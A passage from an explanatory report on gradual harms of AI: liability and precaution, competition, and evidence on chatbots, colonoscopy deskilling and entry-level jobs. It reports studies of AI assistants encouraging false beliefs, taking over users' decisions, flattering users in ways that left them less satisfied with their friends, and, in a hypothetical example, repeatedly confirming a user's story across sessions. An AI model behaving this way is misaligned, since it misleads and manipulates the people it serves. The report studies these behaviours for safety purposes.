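Caution can also prevent inventions, and this loss is hard to notice because the inventions never exist. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) presents a way to estimate such losses. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies supplied polymers and silicone to the makers of medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with these implants, so patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. Others sued the suppliers of silicone for breast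 implants. Implants were a small market for these suppliers, and a growing number withdrew because they decided the market was not worth the risk.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits, to see what happened to other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to those for other devices. Patents by American firms also fell relative to those of foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year,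 but they do not subtract any benefit from greater safety.

They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A few large companies supply AI models to many small firms. If a patient could sue a model's developer over a start-up's faulty diagnostic tool, the developer might stop selling to medical firms. This is more likely if medicine brings in little of its revenue, as implants did for DuPont. A developer that expected to earn a lot from medicine would have more reason to stay and make its model safer.

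The finding does not show that liability reduces innovation in general. Two earlier studies, one also by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability on average went with more research spending or more patents, partly because it rewards safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over medical devices did not slow firms' patenting and seemed to lead them to develop safer products. The important question for AI is therefore which company bears the liability. A law could hold the start-up responsible for its diagnostic tool and exempt the developer of the underlying model, much as Congress did for implants.

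Such an exemption would give developers less reason to look for incremental risk, and a developer that supplies a thousand agencies may be the only company that can see how much they all depend on one system. Liability is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. Unlike a patient injured by an implant, a claimant who went unpaid during an outage could not say which of the agency's 30 changes was to blame.

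### Rules against speculative harms

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer writing under a pseudonym, objects to rules based on conjecture about what AI might do. It is concerned more with mistaken rules than with lost innovation. A widely publicised fear can become a fixed constraint before anyone knows how large the harm is or how it would come about. The rule may then restrict the experiments that would show whether the fear was justified, so the uncertainty persists. The economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues for faster adoption, because some harms are discovered only through use.

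Early rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Engineers design systems to comply with them, and prof serious expects that repealing a rule may be much easier than undoing its effects on the technology. Established companies, which are organised and visible, may welcome this, while the people who would gain from a future competitor often do not know that they would.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made an earlier version of this case in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It proposed an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology and write rules for specific problems if they occur. One of its examples is a taxi trade association that in 2017 urged New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years. Another is the campaign against radio chips in American passports,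 which opponents said would become "terrorist beacons". Passports now contain the chips, and the tracking that campaigners feared did not happen.

The taxi association is good evidence that incumbents talk about caution to protect themselves. They also demand proof of harm, as the makers of leaded petrol did for decades. AI companies are becoming incumbents, and some may gain more from late regulation than from early.

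Instead of speculative rules, prof serious proposes an observatory. Its experts would study how people use a technology, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and hear from those affected. They would report directly to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict its use. He wants those bodies to act on near misses and test results before anyone suffers harm, which is close to the Rio version of precaution.

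Fast reaction, however, works only if someone detects the harm in time and it can still be undone. The agency might meet neither condition. Each of its 30 changes goes as planned, so there may be no incident or near miss to report until the outage. Even if the observatory noticed the danger at change 26, a regulator might take only a day to order the agency to restore its checks, but the agency might need a year to train the staff. ITIF assumes that such cases are rare, because it holds that most innovations pose "modest and not irreversible risks". It accepts precaution for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic, although the German and Japanese shutdowns make this an awkward exception. So even ITIF makes the case for precaution depend on the kind of harm.

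If the engineer is right that early rules can shape a technology in ways that are hard to undo, then so can early decisions to build offices and hospitals around AI.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems, the costs of postponing action often multiply, while the costs of acting early often only add up, so delay may be the more expensive mistake. Suppose that a harm costs $1 million in its first year and doubles every year, and that preventing it costs $3 million a year. After three years, the damage totals $7 million, less than the $9 million that prevention would have cost. After five years, the damage totals $31 million, compared with $15 million for prevention. If the harm stayed at $1 million a year, the damage over five years would be only $5 million, and prevention would cost more than it saved.

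The argument for precaution needs evidence that a particular harm compounds, but the benefits of AI might compound as well. If each useful system makes the next one easier to build, a year's delay loses more than one year of benefits. The paper says only that the comparison can favour precaution "in certain cases", and an official would have to show that her case is one of them.

### Competition between firms and states

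The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned, when announcing its 2019 report, that precaution would weaken a country's economy and national security, particularly if the country was competing with China for influence. The underlying argument is that a faster rival can offset one party's restraint. Suppose a company sells an AI system to 100 benefit agencies and requires them to keep enough trained staff to work without it. A rival drops the requirement, which saves its customers money, and 80 of the agencies switch. The careful company has then lost most of its business, and its requirement protects only the remaining 20 agencies.

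Companies plan for competitors that take fewer precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Governments reason in a similar way, and the American government titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

In late 2026 the argument against delay concerns the use of AI as much as its development. "Delay saps advantage", prof serious wrote in October. If organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, a country's advantage depends heavily on how well its firms and public offices use AI. This adds to the pressure on governments to speed up adoption. But it also suggests that a few months of testing would rarely decide which country gains the advantage, because organisations take years to change how they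 work.

How much a rival can offset a country's restraint depends on where the harm falls. If another country automates its benefit offices, an agency that kept its trained staff still has them, and its caution still protects its claimants, though at some financial cost. But a country that restricts AI tools for designing pathogens gains much less if people elsewhere can use them freely, because the harm can cross borders. It therefore needs other countries to agree and a way to check that they comply.

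A common rule removes much of the problem within one country. If every supplier had to require trained staff, the 80 agencies would have no cheaper supplier to switch to. Governments with large markets can sometimes extend their standards abroad, as European governments did when their bans on American pork led Congress to strengthen meat inspection. Security can also be a reason for caution, because a state whose offices cannot function without AI gives an enemy an obvious target.

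Where no such rule or agreement exists, the competition argument supports part of the case for concern. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because firms and states that hold back will lose to those that do not. Anyone who rejects precaution because slowing down means losing to competitors has to explain what would stop the same pressure from driving adoption past the point where people could still reverse it.

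## What the evidence shows so far

Researchers have measured several small changes that may come from AI. Employment among young Americans has weakened in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Some Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after they had begun to use it, and people who confided in a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Only the chatbot result comes from a randomised experiment. Such experiments assign people to groups by chance, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Comparisons of people before and after AI arrived, or of heavy and light users, also reflect whatever else differed between them.

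### Risky conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might lead someone to a false belief, make a moral judgement on the person's behalf, or take over a personal decision, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

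To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, and agreeing that the government was plotting against the user would be severe.

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
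|---|---|
| Severe risk of a false belief | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk of handing over moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe risk of handing over personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
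| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of a false belief. For this estimate, they apply Claude's rate to other chatbots, although they expect rates to vary between companies. They also argue that repeated episodes compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation shaped by that belief. They could not test this because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

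The ratings are also imprecise. In a test, the larger model came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything as mild would come within one level of every human rating except severe. The small model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

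To measure the trend over time, the researchers used a second sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within personal topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot explain all of the increase. Anthropic released new models in May, but the increase took several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if better models make fewer mistakes, fewer users will give a thumbs down for that reason, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

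Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but less often than average when they regretted something they had done. People seem to recognize a mistaken action more readily than a false belief.

This problem could compound if a company trained its next model on users' ratings, because that model might flatter them more and earn still better ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this loop. Companies often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores possible answers according to what people are likely to prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers and picked the answers that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. This did not change the share of harmful answers much, so that preference model would not have corrected the problem or made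 it much worse.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users and affirm their views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on its effects with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. All three chatbots ran on the same OpenAI model.

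People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. They did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic one.

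The experiment gives good evidence that sycophancy caused these changes, but they were small, and several others did not appear. Of the four main outcomes the researchers named in advance, sycophancy affected only where people wanted to go for advice. It had no significant effect on how well they felt other people understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or how they rated themselves against the average person. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. They also chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep, and these may have produced larger effects than everyday use would. The comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so the results show the effects of sycophancy, not of chatbots in general.

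The effects did not clearly accumulate. The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then stayed about the same. People's feeling that the AI understood them grew slightly from one conversation to the next, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. They measured the effects while people were still using the chatbots, so they cannot say whether the effects would fade afterwards.

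Two further results suggest the problem would not correct itself. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In the three-week study, the effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, so protecting only isolated users would miss most of the people affected.

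### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the updated version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

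That link does not show that heavy use does harm. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot, but the participants decided how long to use it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Heavy use would then be linked to loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect, or had comforted that person a little. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random too. The experiment also can't show that chatbots are harmless. It could show whether voice was worse than text, but because everyone in it used a chatbot, it couldn't show whether either was worse than not using one.

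Following people for longer can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots tended to become lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later tended to use chatbots more, but more use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

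If both patterns are real, they could form a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result. But the evidence for each half of the loop comes from a different measure, and the broader measure does not support the claim that chatbot use makes people lonelier. Another cause, such as illness, could produce the same order of events.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but this doesn't mean it made students lonelier. It would do harm indirectly if it took up time they would otherwise have spent with people. Ibrahim and colleagues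 found no such loss of time over three weeks.

### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it, comes from colonoscopy. During this examination, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare these with those from the three months before the system arrived.

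The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma (a type of growth) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%, before the AI system was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, when working without AI. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, with a plausible range of 16 to 105.

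Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, and that it does not fully explain why some patients were examined without AI once the system was available. The study also does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Something else that changed over those few months could therefore explain the fall in detection.

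The share of women among the patients dropped from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change alone should have raised the detection rate, yet the rate fell. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients afterwards compared with six before. The study therefore does not show that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

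A larger Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
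|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their results did not differ significantly from their starting results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers tested them, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to the AI system's help, then recover once that help is gone. If so, the loss is real but reversible, and an outage would be most dangerous in its first days.

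That explanation is still a guess. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but the doctors in it were gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later examinations, but it included only six doctors.

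The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy comes mainly from one weak Polish study, and most later studies point the other way. Even if the Polish result is correct, patients may be better off overall with AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues say such trials may overstate AI's benefit if doctors who were used to it did worse in the unaided examinations. Zhou thinks that claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

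### Entry-level jobs

The largest measured change is in young workers' employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

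Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and AI has not caused visible job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by 4%. The gap for young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. This resembles the agency's 30 changes, because one unfilled vacancy harms no current employee, and the applicant who would have got the job never finds out.

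Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. The researchers tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the sample since 2018.

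| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Education accounts for about half of it, and what remains could be due to chance. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, so it may most affect the occupations that employ graduates. In that case, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

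Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do a task for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. This gives some support to the view that AI is responsible, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The sample of ADP customers also has too many large firms to represent the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

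*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents the most serious challenge, using American government data and earlier recessions. It compares young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with the rest. On this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. It fell in the same industries by about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–2009 recession, long before chatbots could do office work, so a weak job market can evidently produce a gap of this size without AI.

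In both recessions, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too. During the recent fall, their employment seems to have held up, although that estimate is imprecise. Meng and Chen also found that the recent fall was larger than in most periods without a downturn. They conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that the data cannot show whether AI is the reason. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because in a separate household survey it was about 12% by one method and only 2% by another.

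*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions a related explanation in its summary of the debate, a general hiring slowdown. When firms everywhere hire less, young people suffer most because they are looking for jobs, while older workers already have them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that a slowdown may hurt exposed young workers more, since many of them start work only after university. But they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

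Studies with data on which firms use AI give better evidence about the cause, but their results conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. Meng and Chen cite another study in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. They ruled out any effect larger than 2% on pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is strong evidence against a large early effect in Denmark, but weaker evidence about the United States in 2026, where the gap for young workers kept widening after the two years the study covers.

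People also worry about the loss of entry-level jobs because beginners learn in them. If firms hire fewer juniors now, they may have too few experienced staff in ten years, and by then it would take years to train more. This is still a prediction, because none of the American data can test it yet. Meng and Chen point out that their data cover neither training nor later careers.

### Institutions and effects that combine

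In the Danish study, most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and new AI-related tasks were widespread, but total hours and pay had not changed. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations change more slowly than technology. The study does not show whether staff kept their skills or their influence over decisions, since an agency could employ the same people for the same hours while they forgot how to judge a claim.

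None of these studies measured whether a court's reasons became harder to contest, whether a university's staff lost expertise, or whether readers lost trust in a newspaper. They therefore neither confirm nor refute Hartzog and Silbey's claim that ordinary use of AI destroys such institutions. A change in an institution would also be hard to attribute to AI, according to Li and colleagues, because the institution's results reflect many AI-assisted decisions along with its own practices and other influences. A decline after AI arrived would not be enough to show that AI caused it.

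Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and the account by Kulveit and colleagues both predict that damage in one part of society will make damage elsewhere worse, so a list of separate harms is not enough to support them. For example, a young man who cannot find a first job might spend more time with a flattering chatbot, become less satisfied with his friends, and so lose the contacts who could have helped him find work. Each step is plausible, but none of the job or chatbot studies tracked both people's careers and their chatbot use.

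In the table, "strong" means large studies agree, "moderate" means one good study or several imperfect ones support the answer, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect or conflicting.

| Possible effect | Does it exist? | Does it persist? | Does it combine with effects in other domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encourage false beliefs or take over personal decisions | Moderate evidence that it happens in a small share of conversations | Unknown, because researchers did not follow users over time | Untested |
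| Flattering chatbots make human relationships less satisfying | Moderate evidence of a small effect | Weak evidence, from three weeks of continued use | Untested |
| Heavy chatbot use causes loneliness | Weak evidence, because lonely people may use chatbots more | Weak evidence over 12 months, and the answer depends on the measure | Untested |
| Doctors detect less without AI after getting used to it | Weak evidence, with one study for and later ones mostly against | Weak evidence that any loss fades once AI is gone | Untested |
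| Young workers lose ground in AI-exposed jobs | Strong evidence of a gap in the United States, weak evidence that AI caused it | Moderate evidence, since the gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026 | Untested, including any later shortage of skilled staff |
| Courts, universities, newsrooms and public agencies deteriorate | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies | Untested |

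## Whether harm can be found early enough

Researchers do not yet know whether most of AI's small effects persist or combine, and finding out will help only if people can still reverse the damage. Li and colleagues give three reasons why gradual harm tends to go unnoticed. The first is salience. A disaster attracts attention, and anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous chatbot answer, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing to inspect. The second is attribution. Heavy chatbot use is linked to loneliness, for example, but either could cause the other. The third is measurement. A test of one answer has a clear pass mark, whereas researchers studying people's judgement must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and the average result may hide a small group who were badly affected.

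Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use because people concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. A company would make this mistake if it concluded that a chatbot is safe for years of daily use because no answer in a sample was unacceptable. The opposite mistake is to assume that any change in users is harmful. Good advice changes people too, so a change should not be called a harm until someone has defined what would count as harm and checked for it.

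### What single answers and incident counts miss

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the user accepts. A reviewer who read any one reply would approve it, just as a reviewer at the housing-benefit agency would approve each of its 30 changes.

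Li and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test whole histories. Evaluators would run the same long exchange many times and vary one feature at a time, such as how often the user repeats a worry, whether the user disagrees, the length of the gaps between sessions, or whether the assistant's memory is on. They would then check whether the assistant grows more certain about something nobody has settled, stops mentioning alternatives, or brings up a weakness the user revealed in another context. The test should also show whether the assistant changes course when the user does.

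Software can play the user in such tests, which makes them cheap to run, but a simulated user cannot become dependent or lonely. The tests can therefore show that an assistant behaves in a risky way over time, but studies of people are needed to show that the behaviour hurts anyone. Li and colleagues have not run the tests, and they present their warning signs as candidates that still need checking. They would also match the amount of testing to the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less than a personal adviser that people use for years.

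Governments are putting much of their effort into incidents. In October, a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026). That 55% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or better reporting. The counts are also incomplete. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, and the public learned of several recent ones only through independent research and voluntary disclosures.

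Better reporting would fill the gaps in the count, but it would not help find harm that involves no incident, such as the agency's slow loss of checks.

### Building a warning system

To find such harm, the agency would have to look for it deliberately, and it would have to start by choosing which capacity to protect. Walther, in *Is Your AI System Ethical?*, observes that organisations have measured AI almost exclusively by efficiency, cost and revenue. Every change at the agency would improve all three. It would be better to choose a capacity that the agency could not quickly rebuild and would need if the AI system failed, such as its officers' ability to judge a claim unaided.

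The agency then has to record a baseline before it adopts the system, because two years later nobody can test how well the officers used to do. One way is to plant errors in a set of old claims, ask officers to review them without AI, and count how many errors they catch. Later rounds need new claims that are equally difficult, or the officers will appear to get better or worse when only the test has changed.

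The next measures are leading indicators, which change before the harm occurs. Complaints from families about wrongly refused claims would arrive too late. The share of planted errors that officers catch should fall earlier, and the hours they spend deciding claims unaided should fall earlier still. But the earlier a measure changes, the less certain its link to the harm, since officers might spend half as many hours deciding claims unaided and stay just as good at it.

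An indicator can also lose its value once people have a reason to raise their scores. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* compares this to schools that teach to the test. If the agency paid managers a bonus for high scores, they would coach their officers to spot planted errors, and the scores would stop measuring ordinary skill. Keeping the test claims secret and the scores out of pay decisions would reduce the problem.

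The agency also needs a comparison group without AI. Suppose Parliament makes the benefit rules more complicated and officers everywhere start to miss more errors. Without some offices that do not use the system, the agency would blame AI for the whole increase. It would learn most by choosing those offices at random. The agency can easily arrange such a group at the start, but would struggle to find one once every office has the system.

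Finally, the agency has to set a trigger in advance, a measured level at which an agreed response begins. A director who waits for the results before deciding what level would be worrying can always treat the latest figure as normal, much as Pauly's fisheries scientists did.

### How long it takes to detect a small decline

Suppose the officers catch 90% of planted errors at the start, and the rate falls by one percentage point a year. If the agency runs 1,000 independent tests a year, chance alone would move the result by up to about 1.9 points either way in 19 years out of 20, so a one-point fall can't be distinguished from chance.

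Statisticians usually want two assurances before they rely on a test. The chance of announcing a change when there is none should be no more than 5% (the significance level), and the chance of finding a real change of the size that matters should be at least 80% (the power). For two rounds with the same number of tests, the smallest fall that meets both standards is roughly

2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

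where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and n is the number of tests in each round. With 1,000 tests the answer is about four points, so the agency needs four years. With 10,000 tests it is about 1.2 points, which the officers will have lost by the second annual round after the baseline. The table shows the chance that each round, compared with the baseline, reveals the decline.

| Years after the baseline | True catch rate | Chance of detection with 1,000 tests | Chance of detection with 10,000 tests |
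|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 30% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 87% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 79% | Over 99% |

Whether four years is soon enough depends on how much skill the officers can lose before the agency can no longer cope. If it needs them to catch at least 85% of errors, it would have five years in all. The smaller programme would leave one year to respond, about as long as the agency needs to train new staff, and the larger one would leave three. If the agency needs them to catch at least 88%, the smaller programme would probably detect the decline too late. A faster decline would be easier to detect but would leave less time to respond. At two points a year, 1,000 tests would be enough to detect the decline after two years, and the officers would reach 85% six months later.

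More testing costs money, though not an enormous amount. If each test took ten minutes, 10,000 tests would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Fitting a trend to every year's results, instead of comparing only the first and last, helps a little. With 1,000 tests a year, it raises the chance of detection after four years from 79% to 87%, but the chance after three years is still only about 60%.

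Real programmes would detect a fall more slowly than this. An officer who misses one kind of error will probably miss it again, so 50 tests on each of 20 officers provide less information than 1,000 independent tests would. If they provided only as much as 500 independent tests, the fall would have to reach about six points before the agency could detect it. Using a comparison group also adds chance variation. With 1,000 tests a year in each group, AI would have to cause a fall of about 5.6 points, which would take six years, before the agency could reliably attribute the fall to AI.

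The agency also can't make up for small samples by tracking everything. If it tested 100 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing had changed, it would still get about five false alarms a year. It could keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 near 5% by requiring much stronger evidence from each indicator. But then scores on the planted-error test would have to fall by about 6.5 points to trigger a warning, which would arrive in the seventh year instead of the fourth. A few well-chosen indicators with large samples are better than a long list, so it matters a lot to choose the right capacity at the start.

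### The statistics of tipping points

All of this assumes that somebody knows roughly where the danger lies. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence for warning signs that might not require such knowledge. They looked at tipping points, thresholds at which a lake, a climate or a market shifts abruptly into a different state. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down.

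Suppose that a bad week leaves the agency with 1,000 more undecided claims than usual. If staff clear half of the remaining excess each week, it falls below 100 in four weeks. If they are so stretched that they clear only a tenth each week, this takes 22 weeks. Slower recovery makes each week's backlog more like the previous week's, so the correlation between neighbouring weeks rises from 0.5 to 0.9. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the backlog swings more widely. Its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), where a is the share of the excess left after a week, so it roughly quadruples when a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst could look for both changes without knowing where the tipping point was.

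The method has worked in at least one large experiment. Over three years, researchers added predatory fish to a lake until its food web reorganised, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the transition was complete. But the food web was already reorganising by then, so the result does not show that the signs came early enough to prevent the change.

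A recent study of honeybees was much less encouraging. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first simulated a colony in decline. Warning signs appeared, but detecting them reliably took about 1,600 days of data, and a single year was never enough. The researchers then examined temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived.

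The researchers scored each sign by how well it separated collapsing hives from surviving ones. A score of 1 would mean that every collapsing hive showed the sign more strongly than every surviving hive, and a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Sign | Score from daily averages | Score from readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation between neighbouring readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
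| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

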